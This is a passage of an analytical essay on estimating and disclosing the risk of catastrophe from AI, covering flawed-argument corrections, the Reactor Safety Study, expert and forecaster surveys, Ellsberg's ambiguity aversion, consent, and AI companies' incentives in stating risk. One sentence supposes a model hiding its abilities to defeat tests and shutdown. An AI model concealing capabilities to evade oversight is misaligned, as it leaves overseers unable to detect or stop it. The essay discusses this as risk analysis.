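A probability that comes from an argument or a calculation can also mislead because the reasoning behind it may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this figure is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the argument has an undetected flaw is probably much greater than one in a billion.

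Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The first part of the total risk is the risk if the argument holds, multiplied by the chance that it holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. Suppose a safety report estimates the risk at 1 in a million, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the risk would be 1% if it failed. The first part is then just under 1 in a million, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, about 10 of which come from the chance that the argument fails.

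A guess that 1 in 1,000 such arguments fail may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never come to light, so the true rate of serious error is presumably higher. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the arithmetic. People make mistakes even in simple arithmetic that lives depend on. Hospital staff, for example, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when they give a drug. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

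Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, though physicists had published no such figure. When the stated probability is that small, the chance of a disaster depends almost entirely on the chance that the physicists made a mistake.

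A second, independent argument can reduce this part of the risk. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. For the collider, physicists could also point out that cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars at higher energies for billions of years. Independent arguments are harder to find for AI. A company might say that its tests would reveal a dangerous model and that, if they didn't, staff could shut the model down. Both arguments fail if the model can hide its abilities until nobody can stop it.

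Ord and colleagues say their correction matters little when the original figure is moderately high, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is very likely to be sound, but few people would say that of any argument about superintelligence. Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk and has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong, the total risk is 7.3%. If it is 40%, the total is 19%. So for figures like Hubinger's, allowing for a mistake could change the estimate a good deal in either direction.

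When a very low estimate is wrong, the risk is nearly always higher than stated. Yann LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe from AI below 0.01%. If there is a 5% chance that his reasons are wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the total is about 0.5%, or 50 times his upper limit. LeCun may already have allowed for being wrong, as anyone giving an honest credence should. But a figure that comes from an argument usually leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong, and speakers rarely say whether theirs includes it.

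Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can supply the missing terms, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. Any risk calculated with the formula is therefore partly a guess. That is a fair objection to presenting the total as a measurement, but leaving the terms out amounts to guessing that they are zero.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how pumps, valves and people might fail in combination, and estimated the probability of each failure. They put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. No one has analyzed the risks of AI nearly as thoroughly.

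Few people read the whole study, which ran to thousands of pages with its appendices. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with more familiar dangers. In it, an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident and 1 in 2 million for lightning. A reactor accident that killed a thousand people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out deaths from cancer years later.

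The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but was confident that the study had greatly understated how wrong they might be. The study's team had little data on some failures and no good way to predict what operators would do in an emergency. It also had difficulty accounting for a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. In 1975, for example, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables that controlled many of the plant's safety systems.

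The Lewis group praised the study's methods and wanted the regulator to use them more, but it thought that the summary described the report poorly and that people had misused it in arguments about reactors. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable.

About ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though the radiation that escaped did little measurable harm. American power reactors had run for perhaps 450 years combined by then. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, there was about a 2% chance that any core would have melted. If the true rate was ten times higher, which wider error bounds might have allowed, the chance was about 20%. One accident isn't enough to tell which rate was right.

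The full study had attributed much of the danger to small leaks and operators' mistakes. The accident began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. Someone who had read the analysis would therefore have been better prepared than someone who knew only that the estimated risk from reactors was similar to the risk from meteors.

A town that consented to a reactor in 1976 on the strength of "1 in 5 billion" would have done so without being told how little the experts knew about that figure. Three years later, the regulator decided that this omission was reason enough to stop endorsing the summary. The reviewers had never shown the numbers to be wrong, and the figure might even have been too high.

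### How far the estimates spread

For AI, the closest thing to an outside review is asking many people the same question. The best-known example is still the 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters took part in its four stages between June and October. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on various catastrophic risks.

Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians, which were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The estimate of an AI expert at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th, although both had spent months on the question.

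In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). For a version of the question limited to 100 years, the mean was 14.4% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*). Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025).

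A newer series of surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel also considered different rates of AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then, the median is 10%. So an expert who says 5% may be in a position a little like Ben's. By 2030 everyone will know whether AI has reached either of these levels or is somewhere in between.

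The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks a similar question of four leading AI models. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with brief reasons. On 10 September 2026, the median probability was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The dashboard runs every week, so any figure taken from it needs a date, including Harford's figure of under 5% for 2050.

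| Forecasters | Date | Event | By | Median | Other results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Three-quarters at 1% or less | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | No date | 5% | Mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
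| Experts on the panel | 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | 5% | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models | 2026 | Death of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% | 6% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The 2026 figures are for a less severe disaster than extinction, yet they are much lower than Hubinger's estimate. The panel's median expert puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%. Hubinger puts the chance that it kills everyone by 2036 above 10%, so he considers a far worse disaster at least five times as likely in less than half the time. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives only 5% by 2050. Hubinger may know something the panel doesn't, but someone who hears only his number won't know there is a disagreement to explain.

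These experts give a median probability of 62% that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median is 70%, and the public's is 35%. Much of the disagreement is over whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before that happens.

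Who is asked can matter more than what they have learned. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers, and the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports another survey, in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The typical respondent was something like a junior AI professional, of a kind common in AI safety.

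The form of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but it is a little worrying that their median answer was also 5% when they were asked for a percentage.

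### Averages that nobody believes

The spread between forecasters' estimates measures how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is, so it can't serve as the error bar that a single figure lacks. A hundred experts might all say 5% because they have read the same paper, yet each be so unsure of that figure that she would change it if the paper turned out to contain a mistake. In another field, half the experts might say 0.1% and the other half 20%, all of them so sure of their own figure that nothing would change their minds.

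Averaging forecasts doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the truth either. It helps when people guess the weight of an ox because some guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters of AI risk may share the same biases, which averaging would preserve. Feynman told a story about people who wanted to know the length of the Emperor of China's nose. Nobody was allowed to see him, so they asked people all over the country and averaged the answers. With enough answers, they could have calculated the average to a fraction of a millimetre without learning anything about his nose.

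The AI forecasters may be especially prone to shared errors. Developers train them on much of the same text, and the models can look up people's existing predictions, including those in the institute's own surveys. Agreement among four of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who worked separately.

The average also depends on how it is calculated. In the 2023 collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the two groups' figures were 20% and 0.12%. Their arithmetic mean is 10%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean because it treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally large errors. A newspaper could report either result as the forecasters' average, and both would be far from what either group believed.

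The survey of AI researchers has the same problem. Its mean of 16.2% is more than three times its median of 5%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Two people could cite the same answers, and one report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% and the other that they put it at 16%. Most researchers gave figures well below the mean, but the median would still be 5% if everyone above it had said 99%.

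Someone who thinks the concerned and the sceptical forecasters are equally likely to be right should still average their estimates, which gives her a credence of about 10%. But her 10% would be the same kind as Ben's. If someone could find out which group was right, and the companies would go ahead only if it was the sceptics, her estimate of the risk would fall to 0.06%.

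## Whether it is reasonable to mind unknown odds

A person might accept a 10% risk but refuse the same project if told the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown odds when the stakes are the same. If this preference is reasonable, a single figure omits information that could change her answer, but if it is a mistake, a company might argue that it has no duty to indulge it.

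### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In it, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and every bet pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Wins on | Winning balls | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 | $33 |
| II | Black | 0 to 60 | $0 to $67 |
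| III | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33 to $100 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 60 | $67 |

Most people bet on red when choosing between I and II, and on black or yellow when choosing between III and IV. Both times they pick the bet whose number of winning balls they know.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. If she prefers I to II because it is likelier to win, then

P(red) > P(black).

If she prefers IV to III for the same reason, then

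P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. So whatever she thinks about the number of black balls, she can't have chosen the more likely winner both times.

Her choices break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball loses under both I and II and wins under both III and IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. Savage made the principle one of his axioms of rational choice and proved that anyone who obeys all the axioms acts as if she had an exact probability for every event.

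Ellsberg put the question to people he knew, including several eminent economists and statisticians, but did not run a controlled experiment. Some obeyed the principle, and some broke it and felt guilty. Others studied the contradiction and kept their choices anyway. Savage was in this last group, and Ellsberg admitted he had been reluctant to test him again.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the pattern. A risk-averse person might take a certain $45 over an even chance of $100, although she knows the odds exactly. In Ellsberg's urn, all four bets have the same two possible payoffs, so a person who only disliked risk would still choose the bet she thought more likely to win. Ellsberg also described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they are betting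 on. Many still prefer it when it has only 49 balls of their colour, so they will give up a little of their chance of winning to know what that chance is.

Ellsberg thought that ambiguity depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is, and how consistent it is. On this view, odds can be highly ambiguous even when there is plenty of information. The odds of extinction by AI are an example, since there are many forecasts and they disagree widely.

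### Judging by the worst case

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave this kind of caution a precise form. Their rule replaces the single probability with a set of them (an imprecise probability). The chooser works out an option's expected value under every probability in the set and keeps the lowest result. She does the same for the other options, then picks the one whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

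V(*f*) = min E*ₚ*[u(*f*)], for all *p* in C,

where C is the set of probabilities and u measures how good each outcome is. For Ellsberg's urn, the rule values the four bets at $33, $0, $33 and $67, which gives exactly the usual choices.

Suppose a project would bring a gain of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 5 if it does not, while refusing it leaves things as they are, at 0. If the chance of failure is *p*, the project's expected value is

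(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 5 = 1 − 6*p*.

At a risk of exactly 10%, the expected value is +0.4, so the project is worth accepting. If the risk could be anything from 1% to 25%, the expected value runs from +0.94 down to −0.5, and a person who judges by the worst case refuses. The expected value at the midpoint, 13%, is still +0.22, so she refuses because the range is wide, not because its midpoint is slightly above 10%.

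A range does not always change the answer. This project breaks even at a risk of about 17%, so its expected value would be slightly positive even at the top of a 5% to 15% range. If the loss were 100 instead of 5, the project would break even at just under 1%, and the 10% estimate alone would be a reason to refuse. Extinction is surely closer to a loss of 100 than to one of 5, so many people who believed Evan Hubinger's figure would refuse without hearing any range.

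The width of the range matters most to people whose limit falls inside it. Scott Aaronson's limit of 2%, for example, lies between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Someone with that limit would accept the risk if they heard only the superforecasters' figure and refuse it if they heard only the experts'.

The worst-case rule has an obvious weakness, which is that it gives no advice on which probabilities belong in the set. If Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% counts as a reasonable estimate, the project's worst case is about −5, and one very pessimistic forecaster can veto almost anything. Ellsberg's own rule is milder. It takes a weighted average of the option's value at the best guess and its value in the worst case, and gives the best guess more weight the more the chooser trusts it. With a best guess of 10% and a weight of *w*, the project is worth

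*w* × 0.4 + (1 − *w*) × (−0.5),

which is positive if *w* is above about 56%. A person using this rule would have to know the worst case and also have some idea how far to trust the 10%. A headline figure tells her neither.

### The case that it is a mistake

Ellsberg imagined an exasperated follower of Savage objecting that this caution counts the same doubts twice. The objection would be fair if Ellsberg's cautious chooser thought the worst case had become more likely, but she doesn't. She would act on her best guess if she were betting pennies. When the stakes are high, she also wants to know how badly she could do if the guess is poor, and she prefers options that don't depend much on a number she distrusts.

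Ambiguity aversion raises a more serious difficulty when people have to choose more than once. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that it can lead people to refuse free information. They consider a choice rational if the person would still be comfortable with it after someone explained what it involved.

Suppose a woman has a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and she may add either red or black to it. She adds black, because black and yellow together make exactly 60 balls. Now suppose that, before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, that leaves 30 red balls and between 0 and 60 black ones, so the chance of red is at least a third, while the chance of black could be zero. Judging by the worst case, she would then choose red.

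But if she chooses red whenever the ball isn't yellow, she has in effect bet on red or yellow. Before the draw, she valued that bet at $33, compared with $67 for black or yellow. She can see that the information would make her switch, so she would pay up to $33 not to hear it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at data for this reason should be embarrassed.

If she could force herself to keep to her plan, she would have no reason to avoid the information, but money she had already spent could change her choices. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft of the article, gives an example in which the woman would have to pay for the ticket on yellow. At $30 she buys it and plans to add black. At $40 she doesn't buy it and plans to bet on red alone. The ball then turns out not to be yellow. Whatever the ticket's price was, she now has the same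 information and the same choice between red and black. Yet she bets on black if the price was $30 and on red if it was $40, although the ticket is now worthless either way and one of the first things economics students learn is to ignore money that is already gone.

### Replies to the critics

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* argues in reply that people who mind ambiguity have to give something up, but may reasonably choose what. They might like to hold any attitude to unknown odds, judge each decision only by what can still happen, and carry out every plan they make. Savage's sure-thing principle makes the last two compatible, and anyone who breaks it must sometimes abandon a plan or let the past affect a decision. The woman who declines to hear about the yellow ball still finds the information useful in itself, but she cares more about keeping to her plan. Siniscalchi replies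 that if Al-Najjar and Weinstein would be embarrassed by that, they are reporting their own preference, which no rule of rationality obliges her to share.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider a comparison with people who limit their own choices to avoid temptation. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, because he can't reason himself out of a craving. But the woman, they argue, made up her own way of thinking about the urn and could change it. This seems a good point about urns, because if only her own decision rule keeps her from free information, the rule looks like the problem.

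The objection that minding unknown odds can give someone a reason to turn down free information is less damaging when she is deciding whether to consent. Suppose she judges a project by its worst case and would refuse it as things stand, and refusing has a fixed value of 0. Further research can't make her worse off by that rule. If the results still leave a bad worst case, she refuses, as she would have anyway. If they make even the worst case favourable, she accepts and gains. So a cautious public inclined to refuse superintelligence would have no reason of this kind to turn down free safety research.

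Another reply is that obeying Savage's axioms is not enough to make a person rational. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that someone can obey them all while being certain that smoking is harmless. Rational beliefs also have to fit the evidence, and sometimes the evidence does not support any particular number. They imagine someone at a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" who has no idea whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical objects. He could put the probability that all cydophines are abordites at 72.3% without contradicting himself, but it would be absurd to insist on that figure.

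Gilboa and colleagues give another example, in which a health official has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from one virus but can itself kill, and nobody knows the chance of death with or without it. The official will have to face bereaved parents whatever she decides. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for her to pick a probability arbitrarily and act as if she knew it. She could instead follow a default, such as the profession's common practice, or compare the worst cases. They concede that neither approach is perfectly rational, because a default favours the status quo only because it is the status quo, and the worst-case rule breaks Savage's principle. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice in such situations, though some compromises are better than others.

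This is more convincing than treating caution as a matter of taste, because it explains why someone would want to be cautious. If an official had told the parents that she assumed 10% because the axioms required some number, she would not have justified her decision to them.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two standards that this argument conflates. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, which requires it to be at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set. It is subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that it is wrong. With a range of 1% to 25%, accepting the project is better at 1% and refusing is better at 25%, so neither choice is objectively rational. Refusing under the worst-case rule is subjectively rational. People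 can therefore refuse a project simply because the company seeking their permission has not convinced them.

The critics' own explanation of Ellsberg's results gives some support to caution about AI. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds in everyday situations where someone else can manipulate the odds. If a stranger fills an urn and then invites you to bet on black, he may know that it contains no black balls. They consider caution rational in that situation but mistaken in a laboratory where nobody has rigged the urn. An AI company chooses which estimates to publish, so its audience is not in quite the same position as someone in that laboratory, even though the wording of a post can't change how dangerous superintelligence is.

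### Caution on behalf of other people

A government that pays too much for certainty can harm everyone it governs, while a gambler who does so harms only herself. In the spring of 2009, a new strain of swine flu spread around the world, and the British government had to decide how much to prepare. It could spend £1.2 billion, 1% of that year's health budget, on measures that included enough antiviral drugs and vaccine for the whole population, or spend much less and keep only a limited supply. Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) open *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* with this decision and argue that a policymaker without exact probabilities may be cautious and give something up to avoid unknown odds.

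One reason for officials to be cautious about unknown odds is that the people affected often are. If some citizens mind unknown odds, others are indifferent and few actively like them, a moderately cautious policy is a fair compromise. An official who ignored the citizens' caution would be substituting her own attitude for theirs.

Rowe and Voorhoeve combine this caution with a concern for equality, and the two can conflict. Suppose an official must choose between two policies for two patients with the same illness. Under the first, exactly one patient will recover, but each patient's odds are unknown. Under the second, either both will recover or neither will, also with unknown odds. Equality favours the second policy, because the patients share the same fate. Caution gives a reason to prefer the first, because the official knows that one patient will recover. Extinction is like the bad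 outcome of the second policy applied to everyone, since nobody would do better than anyone else, but no one's survival would offset the deaths.

Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects to Rowe and Voorhoeve's view with a two-stage version of Ellsberg's problem. As with the yellow ball, the trouble comes from applying a cautious rule in more than one step. Such cases are a good reason for governments not to apply the rule mechanically, but they do not show that the British government should have treated a guess about swine flu as a measured frequency.

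A policymaker's caution also doesn't replace consent. An official may reject a treatment with uncertain odds because most patients would want her to, and so deny it to the few who would have taken it. If patients can choose for themselves, she can instead tell them what she knows about the odds.

### Why the range matters to consent

Suppose a company asks the public to accept the project with a gain of 1 and a loss of 5. Its analysts think the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, but the company publishes only their best guess of 10%. Carla goes by best guesses and David goes by worst cases. Both say yes. If the company had also published the range, David would have said no. Carla would still have said yes, because the best guess would have been the same.

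By leaving out the range, the company decided for David whether to mind unknown odds, even if it did not intend to. Whether or not the company agrees with his caution, the range was material to him because he would have decided differently had he known it. Carla would have lost nothing by hearing it. The argument for disclosing the range therefore does not depend on who is right about Ellsberg's urn, as long as many reasonable people are like David.

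Later experiments have generally found the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described, but its strength varies. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or white in unknown proportions, and looked for the chance of drawing red at which people no longer cared which bet they got. Most of the results were consistent with people treating black and white as equally likely, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. The paper also mentions studies of losses in which more people preferred the unknown odds than avoided them.

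That finding makes it hard to apply Ellsberg's result directly to catastrophes. In 2015 the economists Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed the experiments and found that people tend to avoid unknown odds when a loss is unlikely and to prefer them when it is likely. This makes some sense, since someone facing almost certain ruin may find hope in not knowing the odds. Most forecasters consider extinction by AI unlikely, and people usually prefer to know the odds of unlikely losses. But a person who believed Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% might welcome a wide range of probabilities.

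Experiments on medical decisions are closer to the question of consent. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people whether they would vaccinate an imaginary child when the vaccine itself could kill. People were more reluctant when told that only children in a particular risk group could die from it, although no test could show whether this child was in the group. The overall chance of death was the same in both versions, so the missing information alone made people less willing to accept the risk.

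In 2011 Paul Han, a physician who studies medical uncertainty, and his colleagues gave 240 adults aged 40 or over an imaginary estimate of their own risk of bowel cancer, either as a single percentage or as a range. The range made people more worried about cancer, especially those who read it in words instead of seeing it in a picture and those who were not optimists by temperament. In a further experiment with 135 people, which used fuller explanations, the words and pictures had similar effects.

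Han's experiments measured worry, and a worried patient may still agree to treatment. The participants in both studies were also answering questions about imaginary risks. So the results support the claim that some people respond to missing or imprecise odds, but we can't use them to estimate what share of the public would change its answer about AI.

An opponent could accept all this and say that consent does not have to cater to irrational preferences. Surgeons do not have to disclose their star signs, even if a patient would refuse any surgeon born under Scorpio. The legal test is whether a reasonable person would find the information significant, and if ambiguity aversion is a mistake, a reasonable person would not care about the range.

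English law allows competent adults to refuse treatment for any reason, good or bad, but that right does not entitle them to every fact that might lead them to refuse. For example, a patient may refuse a surgeon because he is a Scorpio, but the surgeon has no duty to tell her his birthday.

The comparison with astrology fails for a different reason. People usually give up a plain error once someone explains it. For example, many people will say that a flood caused by a Californian earthquake is more likely than a flood from any cause, and most are embarrassed when they see that the second includes the first. Many of the people Ellsberg questioned saw which principle they were breaking and were not embarrassed. The person who formulated the principle was among them, so it is hard to say that no reasonable person would share their view.

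People who don't mind unknown odds can use the range too. It may help them decide whether to wait for more research, as Ben's two theories did. A company that withheld the range because the public might react foolishly would also repeat the reasoning of the surgeon in *Canterbury*, who did not mention the risk of paralysis in case it frightened patients away.

Disclosing the range will not always make people refuse. A dying woman might have a 20% chance of recovery with an established drug and somewhere between a 0% and 60% chance with a new one. She may choose the new drug because the chance could be as high as 60%. A doctor who told her only his best guess for the new drug, 20%, would have hidden her reason for choosing it.

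### When refusing is uncertain too

In the example so far, refusing the project has a known value of 0. In reality, the value of not building advanced AI is much less certain. Without advanced AI, people may die of diseases it would have cured or in disasters it would have prevented. Another company or country may also build it anyway. If the odds are unknown on both sides, a dislike of unknown odds does not obviously favour stopping.

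Suppose the project would prevent some other disaster, which would also cause a loss of 5. If the chance of that disaster without the project is exactly 2%, refusing has an expected value of −0.1. The project's worst expected value is −0.5, so the cautious choice is still to refuse. But if the chance could be anything from 0% to 20%, the worst expected value of refusing is −1, and the project becomes the better choice under the same cautious rule.

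Ellsberg saw that a rule like his would tend to favour whatever people are already doing, because they think they know the risks. He warned that this confidence may be "self-deceptive", because people may have overlooked some dangers. The health official with the new vaccine is in a similar position, since she doesn't know how many babies will die if she doesn't use it.

If a rival is certain to build the same system with the same risk, refusing makes no difference, and the worst case is −0.5 either way. If the rival is more careless and its risk could be as high as 40%, the worst case after refusing is −1.4, so caution favours going ahead. But if a rival has only an even chance of building it, with the same risk as the company's own project, the worst case after refusing is −0.25, and caution again favours refusing. A company that says "someone else will do it" is relying on two further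 probabilities, and the public would need to hear about both the chance that someone else will and the chance that it goes wrong if they do.

Uncertainty about the benefits, however, counts against the project. The gain of 1 is also a guess, and if it could be as low as 0.2, the project's worst case falls from −0.5 to −1.1. A company that cites an unknown number of future cures as a reason to go ahead can't also expect a cautious person to assume the most hopeful number.

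The two sides also differ in a way that has little to do with unknown odds. If society waits ten years and the delay turns out to be a mistake, people will have died who could have lived, but the survivors can still change course, which is impossible after extinction. This gives people a reason to prefer waiting if they expect to learn something in the meantime, though not if a rival is about to act.

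The objection is therefore right that caution does not always favour stopping. But a single headline figure is still not enough, because people need to know the range of risk from refusing as well as from going ahead. They may not think to ask about the risk from refusing. Ritov and Baron found that people were less willing to vaccinate when told there was a risk group for dying from the vaccine, but telling them there was a risk group for dying from the disease had no effect. People who hear only how uncertain the risks of AI are may make the same mistake and overlook the unknown odds of stopping it.

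## When the speaker has a stake in the answer

Carla and David both assumed the company's 10% was its analysts' honest best guess. A real company wants its audience to reach a particular answer, and the audience knows it. This is the reason for step 3 of the argument, which is that people can't rely on the speaker's word to make up for what a figure leaves out.

Critics accuse AI companies of both understating and exaggerating the risk, and there is some evidence for each charge. Listeners therefore can't treat every figure as a minimum, as they could if companies were only tempted to understate the risk.

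### Reasons to say less

The most obvious reason to understate the risk is legal. In the prospectus it published for potential investors on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Its chief executive's estimate of 25% would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff trying to prove that the company knew about the danger. By mid-November California was suing OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), described the charge as knowingly building AI models without safeguards.

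High estimates also bring political trouble. After Coxon resigned, Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Other politicians object to the warnings themselves. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

Coxon provides the most direct evidence of understatement. In his resignation post, which Axios reproduced, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He is only one witness, and he had just left in protest, but he worked at both companies and took part in the conversations he described.

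A share sale may be a weaker reason to keep quiet about the risk than it seems. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. According to Direct Message News, the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, despite the warnings. An investor who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would have had little reason to stay away. She would lose $83 a share if it happened, but she would not be alive to need the money. Even if she counted that loss in full, it would only justify paying about 10% less. The share price therefore doesn't show whether investors believed Hubinger. A company selling shares has more reason to fear that a high estimate will lead to lawsuits, bans or delays.

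There is less evidence about customers and recruits. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo buying its products, so the company does worry that controversy will drive them away. Admitting the danger could help or hurt recruitment. An engineer with small children may not want to build something that her manager thinks has a one in ten chance of killing them, while an engineer who already believes in the danger may prefer the company that admits it.

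### Reasons to say more

A company that warns its AI may outwit everyone is also claiming that the AI is clever. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic could discuss existential risk for five years while giving up very little, and doing so set its products apart. In a post that Direct Message News quotes, the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about AI that improves itself while telling prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise reads self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, which would mean the company is selling the same capability that frightens people.

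A company advertising its AI has good reason to call it powerful, but little reason to say that it may be uncontrollable. Hubinger admitted that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a wish to advertise doesn't explain that admission well.

Companies may also exaggerate risks to get rules that hurt their rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute proposed holding back AI development. An analyst told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a freeze would help the company keep, and perhaps extend, its lead in selling AI to businesses. The investor David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using fears about safety for political advantage. But he also called for a restriction the company did not want, a pause in its share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

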